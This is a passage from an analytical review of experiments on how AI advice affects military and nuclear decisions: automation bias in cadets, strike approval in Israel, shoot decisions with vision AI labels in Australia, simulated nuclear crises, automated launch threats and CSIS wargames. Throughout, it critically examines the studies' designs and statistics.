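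These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables (14% switching for cadets and 23% for civilians), and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison between the two sentences is probably more reliable than the rates.

In the full nine-country sample, telling participants that the AI system had been extensively tested had a small effect, raising the rate of switching after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn found that it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average and had little effect on those who distrusted AI.

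Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as "justified confidence", which is close to calibrated trust. However, the tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets adjusted their trust to a claim about reliability that was unrelated to the advice's actual accuracy. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, and an officer in a headquarters may have little else to go on, but a supplier's brochure could raise trust in the same way. To find out whether cadets can judge reliability for themselves, researchers would need to give them advisers that differ in accuracy and let them see enough results to notice.

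### Training or skill?

Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work". All the cadets in the experiment had been through that teaching, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Kahn and colleagues think training is a plausible cause but say they can't prove it. Defense One also described an automation bias error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the cadets' adviser was a one-line message about an aircraft. It also wrote that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, but they responded to the sentence about testing.

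The two groups differed in many other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. If knowing about AI were what protected the cadets, one might expect people with more AI background to make fewer of these errors, but the model found no clear sign of that. (It looked only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a hump like the one in the earlier study.)

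The simplest explanation for why the cadets followed fewer of the AI's mistakes than the civilians did may be that they were better at recognising aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing tips are wrong doesn't need to rely on the AI. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so some of the difference in ability probably remains. Researchers could test this by training civilians to recognise aircraft as well as the cadets do. If those civilians then followed as few of the AI's mistakes as the cadets, armed forces would do better to spend their time on recognition training than on lectures about AI.

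The test also covers only errors of commission. In every trial that counted, a suggestion followed the first answer, so nobody could miss an enemy because the system had made no suggestion. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could create the same problem through procedures that required staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warranted, in which case an individual's good judgement wouldn't help much.

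### Approving strikes in Israel

Telling aircraft apart is a job for fairly junior personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), the Israeli study with the replica targeting system, gave participants a decision closer to a commander's because they had to approve or refuse a strike. The web page for a University of Haifa project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan to have military personnel assess intelligence about a target that came from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the humans because nobody could hold the AI to account.

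In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the difference, so it is unclear whether it would change many decisions in practice.

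Officers can be warier of software than of people and still approve too many of the targets it proposes. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70 when a human analyst proposes them and 60 when software does. They trust the software less than the analyst, but they still approve at least 20 strikes they should have refused. Wariness of software therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with press accounts of the war in Gaza, such as *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which reported that the Israeli army used an AI targeting system "with little human oversight".

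A lower approval rate also does not prove algorithm aversion. If the officers had good reason to think that human analysts make fewer mistakes, their preference was justified. To show bias, the researchers would need strikes with known right answers, or participants who knew that the two sources were equally accurate.

A cautious officer may also approve more strikes in total when software proposes the targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who approved every target from the human process would order 100 strikes a year, but if they approved only a tenth of the AI system's targets, they would order about 1,800. Shereshevsky considers this a more serious danger than automation bias, because armed forces have often shown restraint only because they ran out of targets.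 Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and the experiment didn't test it.

### What explanation changed

Participants treated the two sources more alike when they had more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the added detail eliminated the gap between the groups. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post about the study, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If so, the finding rests on comparing two experiments, whose participants may also have differed in other ways.

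It makes sense that evidence would matter more than its source. An officer who reads only "the system has identified a commander in this building" has to decide how much to trust the system. If the report also includes an intercepted call, a photograph and a record of the suspect's movements, the officer can judge those instead, and may not care much who put them together.

But the gap could have closed because approval of strikes recommended by the software rose, approval of those recommended by human analysts fell, or both. A rise would be an improvement only if the extra strikes were justified. A good explanation should make people more likely to approve correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, so a proper test has to include some wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can backfire when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people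 who know little about AI.

The same comment links approving more strikes to a desire for revenge against the enemy, being male, and conservative politics. Software can't remove personal differences like these if officers remain free to accept or reject its proposals.

### Shoot or hold fire in Australia

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, studied quick decisions about whether to shoot. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached. In half of the clip types the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other half a gun or a phone. The trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to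 shoot, but were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips carried correct or incorrect text labels like those of real vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen, and other clips had none. In the first round, the labels had no effect on the decisions of the 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the film was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new trainees.

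The labels still made no significant difference. In the second round, the trainees made the right decision in 72% of clips with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with none. These results don't show that wrong labels help, because 27 people watching 12 clips each made only about 108 decisions per condition, and chance could easily produce gaps of ten percentage points in a sample that small. The experiment could also have missed a real effect of that size. An earlier pilot study by the team had suggested that labels do have some influence.

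After each clip, the trainees said whether they felt they had made the right decision. Most were confident even when wrong, with or without labels, and they were more confident with the blurred film than with the clear one. This question is the closest these experiments come to measuring a sense of control. The answers suggest that soldiers can be overconfident without a machine's help, so researchers shouldn't blame software for overconfidence without checking how people do on their own.

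The trainees also said how the labels had affected them:

| Film and label | Said the label helped | Said it harmed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear film, correct label | 29% | 19% |
| Clear film, wrong label | 19% | 34% |
| Blurred film, correct label | 38% | 25% |
| Blurred film, wrong label | 22% | 45% |

In about a fifth of the answers, trainees said that wrong labels had helped, and in about as many they said that correct labels had done harm. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think trainees liked labels that agreed with what they had already seen and disliked those that contradicted it, whether or not the labels were accurate. That would be selective trust, at least in what trainees said. The table doesn't prove this, because it sorts the answers by whether the label was right, not by whether the trainee agreed with it.

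With the blurred film, participants said in most answers that the labels had made a difference, for better or worse, yet their decisions hardly changed. People can evidently feel influenced by a machine that had no measurable effect on them, and they can also fail to notice real influence. In the earlier experiment by Tossell and colleagues, about half of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice after its first recommendation, but none of them described following it blindly. They gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths are better, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals.

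### Were the clips too easy?

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same experiments in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* and suggest reasons for the result. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

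If the design gave the trainees correct and wrong labels equally often, they were right to be wary, because a label that is wrong half the time is useless. The experiment can't show whether the same trainees would ignore a system that was right 95% of the time.

Most of the scenarios were straightforward, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say, but the camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees mistook it for a rifle. In the researchers' model, when a stranger in military clothing was wrongly labelled, trainees watching clear film had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the stranger held a rifle and a 32% chance if the stranger held the camera. In blurred film, the chances were 87% and 20%. Trainees badly needed help with the camera clips, yet accurate labels made no detectable difference. However, the model estimated one average effect for all the clips in a series, so a benefit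 limited to the camera clips could have gone unnoticed.

The paper draws another conclusion that its own numbers contradict. It reports that trainees in the clear round were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, and infers that they hesitated to shoot. But half of the clip types showed a weapon, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5%, not the 77.6% the paper reports. The figures are consistent if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 68.9% is the share of shots that were right. In that case, the trainees fired in about 68% of the clips, although only about half showed a weapon.

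This matches the results for the camera, but the lesson is the opposite. The trainees were too ready to shoot, felt sure of themselves, and got no measurable benefit from the labels. Supporters of vision AI hope it will prevent this kind of mistake. The labels also didn't make the trainees more ready to shoot, which critics might have feared.

### Reversing a judgement because a robot disagreed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a visual task designed to leave them uncertain, then decided whether to kill. A robot also gave an assessment, which sometimes contradicted theirs at random. Participants often reversed their judgements when the robot disagreed, although random disagreement contains no information about who is an enemy.

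The robot's form made little difference. People trusted a physical robot no more than one on a screen, and in a second experiment they trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike. So the robot's appeal can't be the main cause of Holbrook and colleagues' result, and plainer software might have had much the same effect.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between the experiments is whether people could check the advice. Holbrook and colleagues made the task uncertain, so participants had only an uncertain impression to compare with the robot's opinion. The main West Point analysis used only rounds in which the cadets could see the answer. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this explanation, because people switched answers more often in the harder rounds and when they had done badly in practice. But the Australian trainees, who felt sure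 of their judgments, didn't rely on the labels even when they kept mistaking a camera for a rifle. Reliance may therefore depend on whether people feel uncertain.

What people are told about the system also matters. The Australians knew from the start that the labels could be wrong, and then saw errors. In the aircraft experiments, participants were told that the source of half of the advice had been extensively tested, and after practice nobody told them whether they or their adviser had been right. A commander who gets an honest account of a system's failures and regularly learns how its recommendations turned out is in something like the Australians' position, while one who hears only that the system has passed its tests is closer to the cadets'.

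Higher stakes probably make people more cautious about software, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest. Research outside the armed forces also finds that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and Shereshevsky argues that critics of military AI overlook this. But Holbrook and colleagues' participants were also deciding whether to kill, and they still deferred, so stakes alone can't explain the difference.

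The studies also compare AI with different things. The Israeli team tested whether people approve fewer strikes when the source is software rather than a human. Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people change their minds when a robot disagrees, and compared one kind of robot with another. Both results could be true of the same officer, who might defer to almost any confident adviser but a little less readily to a machine. In Tossell and colleagues' study, cadets changed their choice about equally often for a robot and for a human, so some apparent automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

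The way switches are counted also makes the conflict between the studies look larger. Participants in the nine-country study seem independent because they switched in only about 23% of all rounds with advice, but that total includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If most of the switches came when the adviser disagreed, participants gave way in nearly half of the rounds with disagreement, which is much closer to what Holbrook and colleagues found.

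The cadets did better than civilians of a similar age, but the comparison can't separate the effect of military training from that of skill at the task. The Australian participants were also trainees. None of these experiments tested senior commanders, who seldom identify targets themselves and usually see a recommendation after several other people have handled it. A commander who receives a list of forty targets can't look at the wing tips, and in that respect may be worse placed than a cadet who has seven seconds to look at a picture.

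All the advice in the aircraft experiments, and probably the labels in the Australian one, was right only about half the time, which is too inaccurate for any armed force to knowingly buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Users learn to check a machine that is often wrong and stop checking one that is nearly always right. The low rates of automation bias among cadets and trainees may therefore underestimate the bias in a headquarters where the software has been right for months and then makes a mistake.

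## Experiments with simulated crises: does AI advice make people readier to strike

An AI's long run of correct answers may be most dangerous in nuclear warning, where one mistake could start a war. In a small experiment simulating this situation, people whose AI had a clean record were more than three times as likely to launch a nuclear strike as people without AI. In another study, US national security experts were less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. The two findings are compatible because the first study compared AI with no advice, while the second compared it with human analysts.

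### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, then four more. The duty officer at the command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Air Defence Forces, suspected a computer error and waited for other evidence of an attack before passing the warning up the chain of command. None came, because the system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). People often cite the case as a reason to keep a human between the warning system and the weapons, though this safeguard works only if that person is willing to doubt the system.

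### A warning that the data did not support

An undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea and had 105 seconds for each. Every crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, some harmless ("no abnormalities") and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean the enemy had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first.

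One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment. The student told them it came from a language model trained on military and nuclear material, but the student had manipulated the assessments.

Participants saw the first four crises in random order and learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. In one AI group, the assessments roughly matched the outcome every time. In the other, the AI failed once, reporting an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators didn't look very dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

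The published percentages fit only one way of dividing the 113 participants into three groups:

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI with a clean record | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

People whose AI had a clean record also gave higher estimates of the risk. But the AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators they could read themselves, so anyone who treated it as extra evidence was counting the same reports twice. An AI might still interpret the indicators better than a hurried novice, but four good assessments are only weak evidence of that, because random guesses would match four yes-or-no outcomes one time in 16.

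### How much the launch rates can prove

The main result depends on 11 people. The difference between their group and the group without AI has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 percentage points. AI with a clean record therefore probably made participants readier to launch, but the threefold figure is too imprecise to rely on.

The student acknowledges that a bigger problem is the lack of a group that received the same warning from a human. A respected analyst who put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike might have persuaded just as many people. In that case the experiment would have measured a general readiness to take advice, like the one Tossell and colleagues found in cadets.

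A nuclear experiment could fill the gap by having participants talk to a chatbot, another person or nobody before they decide. A civilian experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), used these three groups. Its participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. That result can't be applied to missile warnings, because giving to charity has no correct answer and no deadline.

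Officials also respond to cues that have nothing to do with AI. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and American and British officials in policy roles were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they read that the public strongly supported it. Public support is not evidence of what the enemy is about to do. If it can move officials towards a nuclear strike, a high-confidence estimate from a computer could plausibly do so too, but the computer's estimate need not be more dangerous than other cues.

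The thesis also can't separate the effect of the AI's estimate from that of its recommendation, because participants saw both together. Someone might have launched because 67% seemed high, or because the system recommended it. Showing some participants only the estimate would separate the two effects and help designers decide whether a warning system should recommend anything at all.

### What a 67% warning would mean to a leader

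Participants' own risk estimates correctly predicted 89% of their launch decisions. People tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. The AI therefore seems to have influenced decisions mainly by changing what participants believed about North Korea. There is less sign that it made them bolder at a given level of perceived risk.

With a threshold of 61%, the participants were also less cautious than one might hope a leader would be. Under the formula that weighs a mistaken strike against a missed attack, they acted as if starting a nuclear war by mistake were only 1.6 times as bad as failing to pre-empt a real attack (0.61 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.6). They probably didn't reason this way, but a leader who thought it four times as bad would need to be 80% sure, and so could fully believe the AI's 67% estimate and still wait. The same software might therefore distort a president's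 beliefs as much as the participants' but cause far fewer launches.

About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and their average age was 27. Only 9% had links to the military and 7% had expertise in nuclear security. The student cites research suggesting that senior decision-makers are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and adds that people may check a machine more carefully when the stakes are real. But stress and time pressure tend to increase automation bias. A real system might also process thousands of indicators that no officer could read, and might have been right for years rather than for four short scenarios. The effect in a real crisis could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the thesis.

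The time limit was realistic for evaluating and reporting a warning. An American warning officer has less than two minutes to do this, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. But that officer doesn't decide whether to launch, and in the thesis's experiment one person did both jobs. In a real chain of command, someone higher up might catch the mistake. They might also see the officer's report as a second opinion, when the officer had only passed on the machine's assessment.

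Participants could choose only between launching and not launching. The student describes an option between the two, putting nuclear forces on alert, and warns that the other side might see this as hostile and respond in kind. Some of the 11 who launched might have ordered an alert instead if they could. Some of those who didn't launch might also have ordered one, so the experiment may have missed a smaller kind of escalation.

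The options people are offered can change their nuclear choices even without AI. In survey research by Slovic and Post, described in Scientific American, people first chose between killing 100,000 and killing two million Iranians to save American troops. When a later version offered three choices (no strike, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, or one killing two million), more people chose to kill 100,000. One possible reason is that the largest strike made the smaller one look moderate. Software that lists an extreme course of action next to a drastic one might have the same effect on a staff, even if nobody chooses the extreme one.

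### Would a leader really listen?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses such scenarios, arguing that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgement.

Leaders may well refuse to hand over the decision to an AI, but that objection is stronger against automated launch than against software that influences a briefing. Participants in the thesis kept the decision, and many who launched may not have felt that they were overruling themselves. The AI's assessment raised their estimate of the risk, and they acted on that estimate as their own. A leader could do the same after a briefing in which nobody mentioned AI, if the warning officer's assessment had started with the software's estimate.

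### What one failure taught

The group that had seen the AI fail launched about as often as the group without AI, and its risk estimates were not significantly swayed by the AI either. The student concludes that a simulated failure during training could protect operators against automation bias.

One explanation is that the failure gave people a reason to keep reading the indicators. Checking seems like wasted effort after four good assessments, especially with a 105-second limit. A bad assessment shows people that the number can disagree with the data, so they may check for a disagreement next time.

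But in both the earlier failure and the test, the AI reported a high risk while the indicators looked fairly calm, so participants may have learned only to distrust that combination. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a different mistake, such as a low risk score during real preparations for an attack, and officers trained only on false alarms might still trust such a score.

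The participants may even have overcorrected and started to ignore the AI altogether, which would be algorithm aversion. This would have produced the same low launch rate, because in the test both a careful reader and someone who ignored the AI would hold fire. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the labels on the screen after the first mistake.

Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate how much a single failure should reduce trust in an AI. The rule estimates a success rate from a few trials by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An AI that has been right four times out of four gets (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%. One that has been right three times out of four gets (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%. The failure is a good reason to check the second system more carefully, but not to discard it. If its failures come mostly when the data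 look calm, users should give its alarms less weight then and keep listening to it the rest of the time.

A researcher could find out which kind of distrust the failure caused by adding a sixth crisis in which the AI is right and the danger is easy to overlook among the 25 indicators. People with calibrated trust would go back to the indicators and find the danger, whereas people with algorithm aversion would dismiss the warning. The experiment would also need more participants. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, the true launch rates could differ by more than ten percentage points in either direction, so the similar results don't prove that the failure fully restored people's judgement.

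No one knows how long the protection lasts, either. Participants saw the system fail shortly before the test, while a warning officer might see a failure in a training course and then spend two years using a system that is almost always right.

### Security experts and AI intelligence

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, compared AI with humans, which the thesis did not do. They ran two survey experiments in which US national security experts read about crises between states. In one experiment, they varied whether AI or human analysts had analysed the intelligence. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed it.

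The Israeli targeting study that Shereshevsky worked on had a similar result. The two studies involved different countries and different kinds of decisions, one about a crisis between states and the other about a single strike. Together, they are therefore stronger evidence than either alone that professionals give less weight to an argument for force when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a human.

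This is compatible with the thesis. Suppose 9% of people would launch without advice, 31% after an AI's warning and 45% (an invented figure) after the same warning from a human analyst. The AI would then make people readier to strike than they would be alone, but less ready than with a human adviser. Every real headquarters already has human analysts, so introducing AI might make commanders more cautious if it replaces the analysts, or bolder if it adds a second warning that agrees with theirs.

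The restraint may not be good judgement. Suppose an expert puts the odds of an attack at 1:4, and a report predicting an attack is six times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. If the expert trusts a human analyst's reading of the evidence, the odds become 6:4, or 60%. If the expert gives an AI's report only half as much weight, so that it triples the odds, they become 3:4, or 43%. Someone who acts above 50% would then act on the analyst's report but wait after the AI's. Whether waiting is wise depends on whether the AI really is less reliable than the analyst.

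The same distrust could also make experts readier to strike. If they give AI reports less weight in general, they should be less reassured when AI finds that an enemy is *not* preparing to attack. An expert who was already frightened might strike despite an all-clear from AI, even if the same report from a human would have persuaded them to wait. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's result on the use of force therefore can't show that AI intelligence would calm every crisis.

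### Professionals who meet unfamiliar AI

Christopher Whyte's article *Bolts from the blue* reports two large simulations that varied how much authority AI had, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he teaches homeland security. The participants were military and policy professionals. Some had no AI, some had AI as decision support, and others faced a crisis in which AI could make decisions itself. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more like people in an ordinary crisis.

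That is mildly reassuring about decision support, but ordinary behaviour isn't necessarily good, and people can be influenced without doing anything unusual. The hesitation could be useful if extra intelligence reveals a false alarm, but a staff that keeps asking for more may be too late to disperse its aircraft. Whyte concludes that familiarity alone won't remove the hesitation, because people are uncertain about who is in command and who is morally responsible, as well as about what the technology can do.

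In another of Whyte's experiments, the AI belonged to the attacker. Almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. According to the VCU Wilder School, they faced human hackers, AI-assisted hackers or a campaign directed by an AI program. Those facing the AI-directed campaign tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more information. Experience and education moderated how people responded to AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the AI-directed campaign.

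Most participants became more cautious, but a small group took risks and acted against their training. They believed that AI would eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general. An average would hide this group, yet in a crisis one reckless person in a key post could matter more than everyone else's caution. The experiment compared people who already held different beliefs, so it can't prove that the belief caused the recklessness. It also provides little evidence about AI advice, because none of the participants had an AI adviser.

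### Blaming a rival's machine

In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's second experiment, also about a rival's AI, experts read about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They thought the accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved.

Experts may blame a government for the risk it took in choosing to deploy an AI weapon. They may also find a human mistake easier to understand and forgive. These reactions could outweigh the excuse that the software was at fault, even though a malfunctioning machine seems less hostile than a soldier who pulls a trigger.

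A commander who expects a rival to excuse an AI's mistake could therefore escalate a crisis inadvertently. Suppose an AI-enabled drone strays over a border and kills a patrol. The government that owns it assumes that everyone will see an accident, apologises briefly and keeps its other drones flying. The neighbouring country sees a government that let a machine kill the patrol and won't even ground the rest. In the Cato Institute talk *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, Lin-Greenberg argues that such perceptions matter because theories of state behaviour often depend on how leaders perceive or misperceive a rival's actions.

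The experiment measured what response experts thought the accident deserved. A president deciding whether to retaliate would also have to consider what the rival might do next.

### Giving up control to make a threat believable

In the experiments described so far, a person could always reject the machine's advice. Schwartz and Horowitz studied automated launch, in which a leader deliberately gives up that freedom. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer that will launch whatever the consequences might make a nuclear threat convincing in the same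 way.

The Soviet Union built something close to this. Once activated, its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker, who made the final choice. The system was for retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation could also help an aggressor.

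In one simulated crisis, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that it has been switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they wanted Britain to take part in the attack.

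| Sample | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people readier to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Yes | Not clearly |
| 117 British Members of Parliament, 2024 | No; about 39% in both versions | Yes; support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |

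The first version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second left that sentence out because a real system might allow someone to override it. The MPs read both threats in the milder wording, in random order.

Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automation can give a state some leverage in a crisis, though they stress how dangerous it would be and call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. In their theory, people back down because they find the threat more believable. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling because the MPs became readier to back down without finding the threat more believable.

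Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their 39% estimate when a computer was involved, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. But if someone weighs only expected outcomes, their confidence in the 39% shouldn't change their decision. This explanation therefore works only if the MPs disliked uncertainty itself, as many people do. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that an MP might find it easier to tell voters that Britain had backed down from an unprecedented doomsday machine than from one more threat by Putin.

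In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points even if NATO did *not* cross it. Crossing the line therefore added about as much danger with automation as without it. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer, so on these figures an automated threat gave no more reason to comply than an ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still encourage people to back down. That would make sense if people expected Russia to switch the system off once the crisis ended, but the same fear could equally be a reason to destroy the system first.

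The intelligence agencies' confirmation also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. A real leader would have to convince the enemy that the system existed, that it was on and that nobody could secretly turn it off. A leader who failed would risk an accidental war for no gain. If both sides used such systems, neither could back down.

The temptation to automate probably varies among nuclear powers. Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and hit back. If so, the states most drawn to automation would be those that fear losing their missiles on the ground. Their officers would also feel least able to wait for a second source, as Petrov did.

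## Wargames with human players: control, uncertainty and escalation

Most people in the crisis experiments read about a situation and answered alone. In wargames, teams can spend hours debating and planning a response together, which is closer to how a headquarters works. In the largest relevant series, some teams had a cyber weapon that could supposedly stop a rival from launching its nuclear missiles, and only those teams used nuclear weapons. That fits the critics' fear that confidence in a technology makes leaders bolder. But the technology wasn't AI, and the wargames that do feature AI mostly haven't tested how its advice affects players.

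### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS held two wargames in early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups got the same briefing, apart from the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how capable it was or how Purple's leaders used it. Neither group knew that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves to escalate whatever the players did.

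In the first round, each player chose three responses to the growing crisis from a list of 24. The list covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, with six levels of severity for each. In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four advisers from Green. In the third, Purple attacked both countries, hit Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

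On most measures, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the first round they chose a similar mix of responses, with a similar average severity. Later they wanted to attack similar parts of Purple's military network and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

The groups did differ in how they signalled to Purple. Among players who didn't know Purple's AI capability, 60% of first-round choices were at level 3, compared with 36% among those who did. CSIS interprets these mid-level moves as a way to test what Purple could do and how determined it was. Players who knew Purple's capability chose more of the mildest signals (10, against 4) because they expected Purple's AI to notice them.

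In the third round, the players who didn't know Purple's capability chose harder conventional strikes. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which means hitting hard enough to make the other side stop. The players who knew chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

The discussions suggest why. The players who knew Purple's capability talked about confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders, which might slow the crisis. The others couldn't tell how Purple made its decisions, so they aimed at its weapons instead. Some also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving worse advice based on old data. In the third round, the players who knew more about Purple's AI were more worried about a limited nuclear strike, and they were the ones who held back.

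### How much 29 players can prove

The gap between 60% and 36% comes from 23 choices in one group and 14 in the other, out of roughly 39 each. If the choices had been independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 100. But they were not independent, because each player made three choices and the players in a room discussed the crisis together. CSIS could also have singled out any of the six levels, which makes it more likely that chance produced a large gap in one of them. Its test of all six levels together found no significant difference.

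The finding of harder strikes in the third round was statistically significant, but CSIS reports at least six significance tests. If six tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

If each wargame had one room per group, there were only four rooms to compare, and the two without information on Purple's AI would be the more aggressive pair by chance one time in six.

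The small sample also weakens the findings of no difference. With about 14 players in each group, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 20% of one group doing something and 70% of the other, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences. The games also couldn't test whether AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI, though CSIS says its results run contrary to that view. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI.

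More importantly for the question of commanders' control and bias, CSIS didn't give either group AI advice. The games varied what players knew about the rival's AI. They are weak evidence that ignorance of a rival's software could lead to inadvertent escalation, but they can't show whether commanders' own software makes them feel more in control.

### A cyber weapon that made teams bolder

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger series of wargames, with 580 players in 115 teams, to study how cyber weapons affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Some scholars expect a state that fears for its nuclear command network to strike first, before it loses the ability to strike. Others expect uncertainty to make leaders careful. A third view is that the danger comes from leaders who feel sure a new technology will work.

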